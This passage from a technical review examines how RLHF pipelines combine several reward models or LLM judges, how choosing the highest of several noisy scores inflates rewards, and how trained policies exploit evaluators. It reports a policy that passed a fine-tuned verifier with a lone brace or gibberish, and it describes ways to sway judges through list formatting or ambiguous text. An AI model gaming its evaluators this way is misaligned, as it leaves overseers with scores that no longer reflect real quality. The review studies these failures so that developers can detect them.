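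Nguyen and colleagues warn that the router may spuriously favour a reward model built on the same base model as the policy. Their scoring method makes this more likely. Each reward model scored a response by the log-probability it assigned to the text, so a model closely related to the policy would tend to give higher scores to responses the policy also rates as probable, and those produce a low loss. In one of their runs, the policy was Qwen2.5-32B and one of the four reward models was a judge derived from it. LASeR won 54.44% of comparisons against the best single reward model in that run, but win rates can't show whether the router favoured the related judge. That would require counting how often the router chose it. The simplest precaution is to exclude reward models related to the policy from the pool.

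### BayesianRouter

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) presents BayesianRouter, a two-stage router that chooses a reward model for each pair of responses. It takes the prompt and both responses as input, on the grounds that a reward model's accuracy depends on the responses it compares.

Before the policy trains, each of four reward models labels about 50,000 pairs whose correct preference is known. A small language model, with 135 million parameters, learns to predict from a pair's text which reward model will label it correctly. Most of the training signal comes from pairs on which one reward model was right and another wrong.

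During training, the router keeps a probability distribution over each reward model's usefulness, starting from what it learned in the earlier stage. For each new pair, it draws one random sample from each distribution and uses the reward model with the highest draw (Thompson sampling). A reward model whose usefulness is uncertain sometimes gets a high draw, so the router keeps trying it. The chosen reward model labels the pair, and the policy trains on it with DPO. The router's reward is the batch's average loss minus the loss on that pair, again rescaled to between 0 and 1. A batch has 64 pairs, so the router gets 64 observations per batch, while LASeR gets one.

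Because the router uses the responses to choose an evaluator, the policy's writing can affect which evaluator judges it. The same evaluator judges both responses in a pair, so neither can win by getting a more generous evaluator than the other. But a bias can still develop more slowly as the router learns. Suppose one evaluator overrates bulleted lists, and the router has learned to send it pairs that contain lists because the policy's loss on those pairs is low. Lists then win more often because they go to the evaluator most likely to prefer them. The result resembles favourable weighting, although no formula in the system connects a weight to a score.

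On AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark for following instructions, Wu and Lu's experiments gave scores of 63.23 for BayesianRouter, 61.86 for the best single reward model and 60.50 for their rerun of LASeR. LASeR trailed the best single reward model on all five of their benchmarks and trailed random selection on one. Its advantage over a well-chosen single evaluator therefore depends on the set-up. Wu and Lu used different reward models from Nguyen and colleagues and trained for one pass rather than ten iterations, so their results do not outright contradict the earlier ones.

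In a separate experiment, Wu and Lu measured the routers' choices directly. They replayed 2,939 human-labeled pairs, let each router pick a reward model for each pair or batch, and counted how often the resulting label was correct.

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
| BayesianRouter, trained on the loss only | 85.68% |
| Best single reward model | 87.65% |
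| BayesianRouter, trained on labelled pairs only | 87.92% |
| BayesianRouter, both stages | 88.23% |

Routers that learned only from the policy's loss beat random choice by about one point but scored two points below always using the best reward model. Adding the loss to a router trained on labelled pairs raised its score by 0.31 points, or about nine pairs. The routers had little time to learn, with only one pass over so few pairs, but nothing in the table suggests that the loss is a good substitute for labels.

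In a more accurate variant, Wu and Lu computed the loss that each reward model's label would produce for a pair, and rewarded the router if its choice had a loss no higher than the average. Accuracy rose from 85.68% to 87.72%. They attribute the gain to the comparison, which removes differences in difficulty between pairs. The comparison also makes the reward depend only on agreement with the policy. A pair has only two possible orderings, so when the reward models disagree, the ones with below-average loss are those whose labels match the policy's ordering. This worked on pairs written by other models, where the policy's ordering was presumably right more often than not. Once a policy has begun to exploit an evaluator's error, the same reward would favour whichever evaluators share that error.

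Developers can also build routers that do not use the policy's loss. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate predictor for each judge, using human expert scores to label each of the judge's past ratings as good or bad. In *RLAR* (2026), a language model picks a reward model after reading the query, the candidate responses and descriptions of the available models. This was more accurate than averaging many reward models, and the average got much worse as it grew to 50 models. Both methods avoid rewarding agreement with the policy. But the wording of a response can influence a language model that reads it, so an auditor should test whether rewording a response changes which reward model is picked.

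### Router collapse

*Router collapse* is when a router settles on one option regardless of its input. Wu and Lu found that LinUCB often did this within a few batches. They suspect that the contexts were too similar and that there were too few observations of each reward model. The numbers in LASeR make this plausible. Its context vector has 4,096 entries, so the router estimates 16,384 weights for four reward models, but one pass through the GSM8K mathematics problems gives it only about 420 observations.

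A simplified case shows how the lock-in happens. Suppose every batch has the same context vector, of length 1, and the router's reward averages 0.5 whichever reward model it uses. Untried reward models start with a predicted usefulness of zero. After $n$ choices of one reward model, its LinUCB value is about

$$0.5\,\frac{n}{n+1} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

and the value of an untried one stays at $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the first reward model's value is 0.46 after a single use and never falls below 0.3, so the router never tries the others. With $\alpha = 1$, the value after one use is 0.96, and the router moves on to an untried reward model. Whichever evaluator came first can therefore keep its place without being better than the rest.

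A feedback loop could add to the problem. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) describes one in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each input to one of several subnetworks. A subnetwork that receives more inputs learns faster, so its loss falls and the router sends it still more. With evaluators, the learning happens in the policy, because the evaluators stay fixed during training. If the router often picks one evaluator, the policy learns that evaluator's preferences, the policy's loss on that evaluator's labels falls, and the router's reward for picking it rises. The loop should be stronger when the DPO reference stays fixed throughout training, as it usually does in the set-up Wu and Lu describe, because the policy's margins then accumulate without a reset. Neither group tested this explanation.

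LASeR's context vector comes from the model being trained, which raises a further concern. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) studied forecasting models in which the router's input came from layers that were also learning. Those layers could adapt to suit one subnetwork, so the router sent it more of the inputs. Routing on the raw input removed that feedback loop. LASeR does not have this loop, because no gradient passes from the router's choice to the policy. However, its context vectors drift as the policy trains, so the router's older estimates refer to vectors that the policy no longer produces. Computing the vectors with a frozen copy of the policy would prevent the drift.

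Always choosing one evaluator can work well. In Wu and Lu's replay, a router stuck on the best reward model would have labelled 87.65% of pairs correctly, two points more than LASeR did. The harm comes from settling on the wrong evaluator, and overall accuracy may not reveal it. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) examined routers that pick a model to answer each question. They were right 79.3% of the time, the same as always giving the most common answer, and changing their input features made almost no difference. On medical questions, the collapsed router reached 39.2%, while a perfect one could have reached about 83%. Besides monitoring weight shares during training, an auditor can run the same check by giving the router context vectors from unrelated prompts and seeing whether its choices change.

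(The term has another meaning in work on choosing answering models. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) uses "routing collapse" for a tendency, documented by Lai and Ye, to pick the most expensive model as the budget grows.)

Freezing the router stops the policy's loss from influencing the choice of evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues trained LASeR's router on general user prompts, then used it without further updates to train a new policy on the reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 76.24%, compared with 76.32% when the router kept learning. This result suggests that letting the policy's loss update the router throughout training improves accuracy very little.

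### Weighting judges by their confidence

A weight based on confidence also doesn't depend on the scores, at least in principle. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues for such a weight because GRPO treats every score as equally reliable, even though a policy that explores will write unusual responses that the reward model cannot judge well. In its example, the reward model has the highest uncertainty on a response that breaks an instruction to be brief and uses bold formatting and repeated buzzwords, and GRPO's standardisation amplifies that response's undeserved score. Reducing the influence of uncertain scores would help in that case.

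Liu and colleagues built a confidence weight into RaRE, short for Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles. From the probabilities that a judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5, the code computes the judge's expected rating $E_j$, the variance of its ratings, and a confidence

$$c_j = \frac{1}{1+\text{Var}_j}$$

The reward is the confidence-weighted average of the judges' expected ratings, divided by 5. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 5, and another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3. The second judge's expected rating is 2 and its variance is 1, so its confidence is 0.5. The weighted average is $(1 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 2)/1.5 = 4.0$, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

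In this example, the policy could earn a higher reward by making the strict judge less certain. With that judge's expected rating still at 2, the average would rise to 4.25 if the judge's variance rose to 2, and fall to 3.5 if the variance fell to 0. Ambiguous or confusing text could therefore raise the reward even if neither judge's expected rating increased.

The expected rating also limits how low a judge's confidence can be. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge with expected rating $E$ can have a variance of at most $(5-E)(E-1)$. An expected rating of 3 allows a variance of up to 4, so the confidence can be as low as 0.2. An expected rating of 4.99 allows a variance of only 0.04, so the confidence is at least 0.96. The bound is symmetric, so a rating near 1 also guarantees a high weight. But a lenient judge gives many ratings near 5, while a stricter judge with mild objections will often give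 ratings in the middle of the scale, where its weight can be much lower. With such a pair of judges, the rule can behave much like favourable weighting.

Liu and colleagues report a case in which a question asked whether a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother could be overridden. The rubric required the response to say that it should not be, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 and a DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96. Depending on the DeepSeek judge's variance, the confidence-weighted average would be between about 3.5 and 4.4, so confidence weighting could make the mistake worse but could hardly correct it.

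*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are correct. As one remedy, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a simple linear model on the judge's internal activations to predict how likely its verdict is to be right. A correction fitted to one kind of task may not hold on another, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats that transfer as something to test separately. It also notes that poor calibration arises even when nothing is being optimised against the judge. Training a policy adds optimisation pressure, so developers should compare each judge's confidence with human labels on responses from the current policy.

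Routing by confidence has the same weakness. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (Xu et al., 2025) sends a pair to an LLM judge, which takes more compute, only when the reward model is unsure of it. This works better than choosing the same number of pairs at random. But the judge never sees the reward model's confident mistakes, and training rewards a policy for finding them.

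RaRE's code has a fallback that also needs checking. If a judge's provider does not return probabilities, the code sets that judge's confidence to 1, as if the rating were certain. The result is a plain average if every judge lacks probabilities, but if only one does, that judge always gets the maximum weight. This could happen without any change by the developer. The service Liu and colleagues used for DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, stopped returning probabilities after their main experiments.

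### Dropping responses on which judges disagree

RaRE's second component discards responses that the judges rate very differently. The code divides the gap between the highest and lowest rating by 4, the width of the scale. If the result exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the code replaces the response's reward with the average of the remaining responses in the group. The response's advantage is then zero, so it has no direct effect on the update. Liu and colleagues used $\tau = 0.30$ for medical questions, which allows a gap of up to 1.2 points. The ratings of 5 and 2 in the worked example are 3 points apart, so the full method would discard that response.

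The table gives their scores on HealthBench, the health benchmark, for a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 0.257 before training.

| Training reward | All responses kept | Disagreements dropped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain average | – | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 | 0.364 |

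Confidence weighting alone scored 0.330, slightly below training on either judge alone, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. Also dropping cases where the judges disagreed raised the score to 0.364, clearly above both. Because GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark, Liu and colleagues had an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade the answers. The full method still came first, with 0.355. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 0.339 to 0.308, which suggests that part of its apparent gain came from being graded by the same model that trained it.

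It is harder to tell which component caused the improvement. Dropping responses the judges disagreed on added 3 to 4 points when two judges supplied the reward, but only 0.3 when GPT-4o-mini supplied it alone and the second judge was used only as a filter. The filter seems to help mainly by fixing the combined reward, because it removes the responses for which the choice of weights matters most. With the filter on, switching from a plain average to confidence weighting added 6.9 points, but that comparison also replaced whole-number ratings with expected ratings, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights.

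Liu and colleagues also compared ways of measuring confidence, keeping the filter on and using 1,000 of the prompts. The untrained model scored 0.266, and training with the variance formula raised the score to 0.336. Two other methods made the policy worse than the untrained model. Weighting each judge by the probability of its most likely rating scored 0.214, and using only the rating of the judge with the highest such probability, which they call winner-takes-all, scored 0.198. The probability of the top rating doesn't reflect how far apart a judge's possible ratings are. A judge split 60–40 between 4 and 5 gets the same weight as one split 60–40 between 1 and 5, while the variance formula gives them confidences of 0.81 and 0.21.

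Winner-takes-all can also score responses in the same group with different judges. Suppose a lenient judge rates two responses 4.4 and a strict judge rates both 3.4. If the lenient judge is more confident about one response and the strict judge about the other, the rewards differ by a full point even though each judge rated the responses equally. GRPO then reinforces one response and discourages the other. The filter does not catch this because a gap of 1.0 is within the limit.

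These differences are surprisingly large, given that the filter had already removed every response with a gap above 1.2. The score also rises and falls as the threshold changes. For the same two judges on half of the benchmark, it was 0.331 with no filter, 0.235 at $\tau = 0.25$, 0.365 at 0.30 and 0.337 at 0.35. Some of these swings may be due to chance, because the reported intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions for which Liu and colleagues trained five times, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confidence weighting without the filter scored 0.372 there, below GPT-4o-mini's 0.400.

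The filter can keep a lenient judge's high ratings out of the reward. In four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek judge, it removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.61% of those removed. GPT-4o-mini was consistently more lenient, so the disagreements did not come from independent random errors. Without the filter, its high ratings would often have carried a high confidence weight.

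Discarding a response is weaker than penalising it. A response that fools only the lenient judge gets an advantage of zero, while an ordinary bad response gets a negative one, so training still favours the deceptive response over the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues point out that the filter also discards cases in which one judge spots a safety problem that the other misses. The filter offers no protection when both judges make the same mistake. In a HealthBench category covering emergencies, all seven trained policies for which Liu and colleagues give a breakdown scored lower than the untrained model, including the one trained with the full method.

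## Estimating how much selection alone raises scores

The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even when no evaluator is lenient. If a run trains on the maximum, the combined reward will therefore be higher than the responses' true quality starting with the first batch, before the policy has learned to exploit anything. This *selection inflation* depends on the number of scores and the size of their errors, so developers can estimate it before training. Under the exponential rule, the inflation is between the mean's and the maximum's, and it approaches the maximum's as $\tau$ shrinks.

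### The highest of several scores

Suppose evaluator $k$ gives a response the score $r_k = q + e_k$, where $q$ is the true quality and $e_k$ is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Every score contains the same $q$, so the highest score is $q$ plus the largest error. If the errors are independent, the highest of $K$ scores exceeds $q$ by $\sigma m_K$ on average, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution:

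$$m_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a more general form of this integral, which a computer can evaluate for any $K$. The inflation is about $0.56\sigma$ for two evaluators, $1.03\sigma$ for four and $1.42\sigma$ for eight. The figure for two is easy to check because the higher of two scores is their average plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias and the gap averages about $1.13\sigma$, so the inflation is half of that.

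*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis. If a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, that project's actual value will tend to fall short of the estimate. With three equally good options, the expected shortfall is $0.85\sigma$. It shrinks when the options truly differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. The shortfall is $0.54\sigma$ when the options are $\sigma$ apart and $0.21\sigma$ when they are $2\sigma$ apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced figures that were too low. Evaluators scoring a single response all estimate the same quality, so they are always in the worst case, where the options are equal.

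Errors are rarely independent. If every pair of evaluators has errors with correlation $\rho$, each error splits into a part common to all evaluators and a part of its own:

$$e_k = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,z_k\right)$$

where $z_0$ and the $z_k$ are independent standard normal variables. The common part moves every score equally, so it has no effect on which score is highest, and it averages zero. The inflation is therefore $\sigma m_K\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how results for any $\rho$ follow from the independent case. For four evaluators, the inflation falls from $1.03\sigma$ to $0.73\sigma$ at $\rho = 0.5$ and to $0.33\sigma$ at $\rho = 0.9$. This does not make correlated evaluators safer, because the common error stays in the score and no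 way of combining the evaluators removes it.

Once developers have scores for a few hundred responses from the starting policy, they can estimate the inflation without a formula. For each response, they subtract the mean of its scores from the highest score, then average the results. To compare this with the formula's prediction, they can calculate $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ by dividing the standard deviation of the difference between two evaluators' scores by $\sqrt{2}$. If the measured inflation is much larger than the formula predicts, the evaluators differ in leniency or accuracy, or their errors are not normal.

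Estimating $\sigma$ and $\rho$ separately requires responses of known quality, because an error common to all evaluators cancels out when their scores are compared. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, recommends scoring such responses repeatedly. The variation between one evaluator's repeated scores shows its random noise, and the difference between its average score and the known quality shows its lasting bias on that response. Comparing these biases across evaluators shows how much they have in common. The correlation between raw scores does not isolate this shared error, because good responses raise all the scores together.

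### Choosing among responses as well

GRPO compares several responses to a prompt, and DPO pairs often come from a larger group, so errors also affect which response ranks highest. The table gives the combined reward minus true quality, in units of $\sigma$, for four independent evaluators and eight equally good responses.

| Rule | One response, average | Top response of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.03 | 2.07 |
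| Mean | 0 | 0.71 |
| Minimum | −1.03 | −0.09 (median) |

Under the maximum, the top combined reward is the highest of all 32 scores, which is about $m_{32}\sigma = 2.07\sigma$ too high. One evaluator scoring 32 responses would produce the same inflation, but here there are only eight responses in which to find real quality. Under the mean, averaging four independent errors halves their standard deviation, so the highest of the eight averages is $1.42 \times 0.5\sigma = 0.71\sigma$ too high.

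Taking the minimum selects the lowest of each response's four errors, and choosing the top response then favors the highest of those eight minimums, so the two effects nearly cancel. The median is easier to calculate than the average. A response's four errors all exceed $x\sigma$ with probability $(1-\Phi(x))^4$. The top response's error is therefore below $x\sigma$ with probability $\left[1-(1-\Phi(x))^4\right]^8$, which equals one half when $x$ is about −0.09, so the median error is about $-0.09\sigma$.

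The figure of $2.07\sigma$ overstates the harm of taking the maximum in this idealised case. About half of it is the $1.03\sigma$ that the maximum adds to every response on average, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average. The ranking depends on how much the error varies between responses. The error's standard deviation is $0.5\sigma$ under the mean, $0.70\sigma$ under the maximum or minimum, and $\sigma$ for a single evaluator. If the evaluators are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the maximum ranks responses better than any single evaluator, though not as well as the mean.

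When the responses differ in quality, part of the top response's lead reflects higher quality. Arbuzov gives the overstatement as $m_n\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}$ for the best of $n$ responses, where $V$ is the variance of the error and $\lambda$ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. Suppose quality also has standard deviation $\sigma$. For the mean of four evaluators, $\lambda$ is 0.8, so the top response of eight is about $1.27\sigma$ better than average and its score overstates its quality by $0.32\sigma$. The response chosen by the maximum would be about $1.17\sigma$ better than average, and the one chosen by a single evaluator about $1.01\sigma$ better.

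If the responses are equally good, their ranking is all noise, and GRPO magnifies that noise by dividing by the group's standard deviation. With a single evaluator or the evaluators' mean, the top response of eight gets an advantage of about 1.58 on average, however small $\sigma$ is. These errors favour different responses in different batches, so they mostly slow training rather than push it in a consistent direction.

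Shared error matters much more here than for a single response, because it varies between responses and a high value can put one of them on top. At $\rho = 0.5$, the top response's overstatement under the mean rises from $0.71\sigma$ to $1.13\sigma$, while under the maximum it stays close to $2\sigma$. Adding evaluators helps only up to a point. Arbuzov calculates the effect for a leaderboard of 20 equally good models, where each judge has random noise and a bias toward particular models. One judge overstates the winner by 2.09 units on the paper's scale. Ten judges reduce this to 0.66 if their biases are independent, but only to 1.07 if the biases have a correlation of 0.9. With that correlation, no number of judges would bring it below 0.89.

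### Lenient and noisy evaluators

The calculations so far treat the evaluators as interchangeable. If two evaluators are equally accurate except that one adds $\sigma$ to every score, the gap between their scores has mean $\sigma$ and standard deviation $1.41\sigma$. The lenient evaluator therefore gives the higher score with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or about 76%. Against three evaluators without this offset, it gives the highest score about 55% of the time, compared with 25% if all four were interchangeable.

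With fixed weights, this offset would cancel in GRPO. Under the maximum, it also determines which evaluator sets the reward, so the stricter one has no effect on the reward for 76% of responses. The inflation is $1.20\sigma$ with these two evaluators, compared with $0.56\sigma$ for two equal ones.

Developers can remove a constant offset by *standardising* the scores, which means subtracting each evaluator's average over a large batch and dividing by its standard deviation. This works less well when the leniency applies only to some responses. Suppose one evaluator adds $2\sigma$ to any response containing a bulleted list, 10% of responses contain one, and all are equally good. The leniency raises the evaluator's average by only $0.2\sigma$, so standardising leaves most of it in place. On responses with lists, this evaluator outscores an otherwise identical evaluator 92% of the time before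 standardising and 88% afterwards. After standardising, it scores higher on only 45% of the other responses, so its share over the whole batch is 49%. An auditor who checked only the overall weight share would conclude that the two evaluators were balanced.

Noise has a similar effect at the top of the ranking. If two evaluators have no bias but one has errors twice as large, each gives the higher score on half of all responses, but the noisier one gives more of the extreme scores. When both score eight equally good responses, the noisier evaluator gives the highest of the 16 scores about 86% of the time. Arbuzov gives an extreme example from auctions, where the highest estimate wins. A bidder who knows the item's exact value and faces nine others wins only if all nine guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. With four evaluators, a perfectly accurate one would give the highest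 score only one time in eight.

Dividing by the standard deviation evens out the spread, but the noisier evaluator's high scores remain less trustworthy. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse moves each estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability before comparing them. If true quality varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, a score with errors of size $\sigma$ would keep half its distance from the average, and one with errors of size $2\sigma$ would keep a fifth. The more accurate evaluator would then provide most of the highest scores. This calculation requires labelled responses, and it corrects for noise but not for leniency towards lists.

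### Overestimation in Q-learning

This bias occurs in Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Each update uses the highest estimated value among the actions available next. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrates the consequences with roulette, where a player can make 170 different bets or walk away. Nearly every one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at more than \$22 in one configuration and more than \$9 in another.

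The errors grew so large because Q-learning uses its estimates to compute later ones. Fixed evaluators have no such loop, so selection inflates their scores only by the amounts calculated above. The bias does not require normal or independent errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if $m$ estimates of the same value are right on average but have a mean squared error of $C$, the highest exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For four scores with a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$, this minimum is $0.58\sigma$.

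They also noted that overestimating every action by the same amount would not change the policy, just as the constant part of the inflation from taking the maximum cancels in GRPO. In practice, the overestimates were uneven. In some of the Atari games they tested, the player's scores dropped when the overestimates began, and a method that reduced them gave much better results on several games.

A *double estimator* corrects for this upward bias by using one set of estimates to choose an action and an independent set to value it. An action that the first set overrates by chance gets an unbiased estimate from the second. The resulting estimate of the highest value is unbiased when all the actions are equally good, but otherwise can be too low on average. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013), in a related analysis of cross-validation, found that this downward bias can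 be larger than the upward bias it replaces.

Developers who use language-model judges could apply the same idea by sampling two ratings from each judge. They would use the first ratings to choose which judge counts, and that judge's second rating as the reward. This would remove the inflation caused by random variation between ratings, but not the inflation caused by a judge's consistent bias toward lists, which would raise both ratings.

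Experience with Q-learning suggests that getting independent estimates is the hard part. A common shortcut takes the second estimate from an older copy of the same network, which *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls only a partial remedy. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) found that the shortcut helped little when the policy changed slowly, because the two copies were too similar. Two separately trained networks worked better but still overestimated. The paper therefore takes the minimum of the two estimates, arguing that an underestimate does less damage because the policy avoids the underrated action instead of repeating it. Taking the minimum also favours actions with less noisy value estimates.

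### What training adds

Fujimoto and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which the value estimate for a poor action is too high, and the next policy update reinforces that action. Unlike selection inflation, this effect can grow as training continues. The policy can learn to produce responses with large evaluator errors more often if the errors depend on the response, but not if they are new every time, because then nothing about the response predicts them.

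Return to the two evaluators with random errors of size $\sigma$, one of which adds $2\sigma$ to responses with lists. With no standardising, the average errors in the combined reward, in units of $\sigma$, are:

| Rule | No list | List | Reward for adding a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.56 | 2.05 | 1.49 |
| Mean | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | −0.56 | −0.05 | 0.51 |

If 10% of the starting policy's responses contain lists, the average combined reward under the maximum is $0.71\sigma$ too high in the first batch. Once every response contains a list, it is $2.05\sigma$ too high. The evaluators' random errors are the same size throughout, so the $1.34\sigma$ increase comes entirely from the change in the policy, not from selection inflation.

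Training can also reach much larger errors than a calculation based on eight responses suggests. Choosing the best of eight finds only errors that the current policy already produces fairly often, but over thousands of updates, a response that was once extremely rare can become the usual one. The formulas therefore give a starting level for the combined reward, not an upper limit on reward hacking.

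### When more selection lowers quality

In the normal model with equally accurate evaluators, a higher score always predicts a response that is at least as good on average, so selection makes scores overstate quality but doesn't reduce quality itself. This prediction fails in experiments with *best-of-n* selection, in which a system samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As $n$ grows, true quality often rises at first and then falls. Arbuzov points out that normal errors cannot produce this pattern. The policy does not change in these experiments, so the fall comes from selection alone.

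Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that, under fairly broad conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or turns exactly once, so it can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the training score match true quality except at the top, where higher scores meant lower quality. True quality rose and then fell as $n$ increased. They also tested a less greedy method, which picks each response with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Even with only the top 5% of scores wrong, this method gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50. It resembles the exponential weighting rule, but it spreads the choice over responses and leaves the scores unchanged.

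Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested selection on simulated robots in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. A policy generated up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors selected among them. When the task was to place a frying pan, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196. In an accurate simulator, the reward for those actions was about 0.004 with 5 candidates and −0.001 with 75.

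The average effect was milder. Across 60 cases and three types of simulator error, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of episodes that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for an accurate simulator. Selecting with the imperfect simulator still helped, but it missed much of the available gain. In one group of tasks, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, though Khattar and colleagues chose that group because it showed the problem clearly.

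One of the three errors was normally distributed noise in the predicted positions of objects. Normal noise in an evaluator's input can produce non-normal errors in its score, because a small change in position can switch the simulator's prediction from success to a collision. In one task with this noise, the completion rate fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75, although each figure comes from only ten episodes.

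The formulas underestimate the inflation when errors are rare and large. Suppose four evaluators score eight responses that all deserve 0, and each evaluator gives 0 except for a 2% chance of giving 1. The errors have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the normal formula predicts an average top score of about 0.31. The top score actually averages 0.48, because the chance of at least one mistake among 32 scores is 48%. Accept-or-reject verifiers make only this kind of error, so their false-acceptance rate is more informative than $\sigma$.

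Van Hasselt gives an upper bound that holds whatever the distribution of the errors. For $M$ unbiased scores with equal variance, the highest exceeds the true value by at most $\sigma\sqrt{M-1}$ on average. The limit is $1.73\sigma$ for four scores and $5.57\sigma$ for 32, compared with $1.03\sigma$ and $2.07\sigma$ under the normal model. But a rarely triggered error may not appear in a few hundred labelled responses, and then both the estimate of $\sigma$ and the bound will be too low. Khalaf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reward hacking can still occur with such heavy-tailed errors even when training penalises drift from the original model.

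When scores are bounded, an estimate of the inflation from selection made with a weak starting policy may be too high for a stronger one. On a scale from 1 to 5, no evaluator can overrate a response that deserves a 5, and several evaluators may tie at the top, so the inflation shrinks as responses improve. Developers can update the estimate by averaging the highest score minus the mean score over the policy's current responses.

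## Testing the evaluators for false acceptance before training

When evaluators only accept or reject, taking the maximum means accepting a response if any of them accepts it. The combined reward is then too high whenever at least one evaluator makes a *false acceptance* (accepts a bad response). Developers can measure how often this happens before training, without the assumptions about error sizes that continuous scores require.

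### Why developers use an "any" rule

Rules that accept a response if any evaluator accepts it are already common in mathematical training because the usual verifier rejects many correct answers. This verifier is a program with hand-written rules for matching answers to a reference. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular programs of this kind. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference gave the same angle as π/4. On general science questions, the three programs rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

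A *hybrid verifier* recovers some of these answers. The rules check every response, and a language model rechecks those the rules reject. A response passes if either accepts it, so the reward is the maximum of two binary scores. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters as the second checker. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, report that another hybrid, TinyV, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%. Its false-acceptance rate is unreported.

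### A more accurate verifier that the policy exploited

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on about 20,000 examples of correct verification. On responses that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned version recovered 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. A developer choosing by these figures would pick the fine-tuned version.

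In training, the policy learned to exploit it. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a held-out evaluator they call the oracle, grade responses to 1,000 training problems. In a separate check, its verdicts had closely matched those of two human annotators. The training reward stayed close to the oracle's for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped, and the oracle's reward and the benchmark accuracy later collapsed. Even the best checkpoint reached only 55.6%, barely above the result for the rules alone.

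The same thing happened on two other datasets, after about 400 steps on one and 200 on the other, which covered general science. The policy trained on the general science dataset scored 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 41.4% after training with the rules alone and 36.4% before any training.

The policy's two main tricks were to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of gibberish. In one example, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy answered with a lone brace. In its written reasoning, the verifier treated the brace as the set {0.3}, concluded that this set was equivalent to the number, and accepted the answer.

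### A probe that needs no training run

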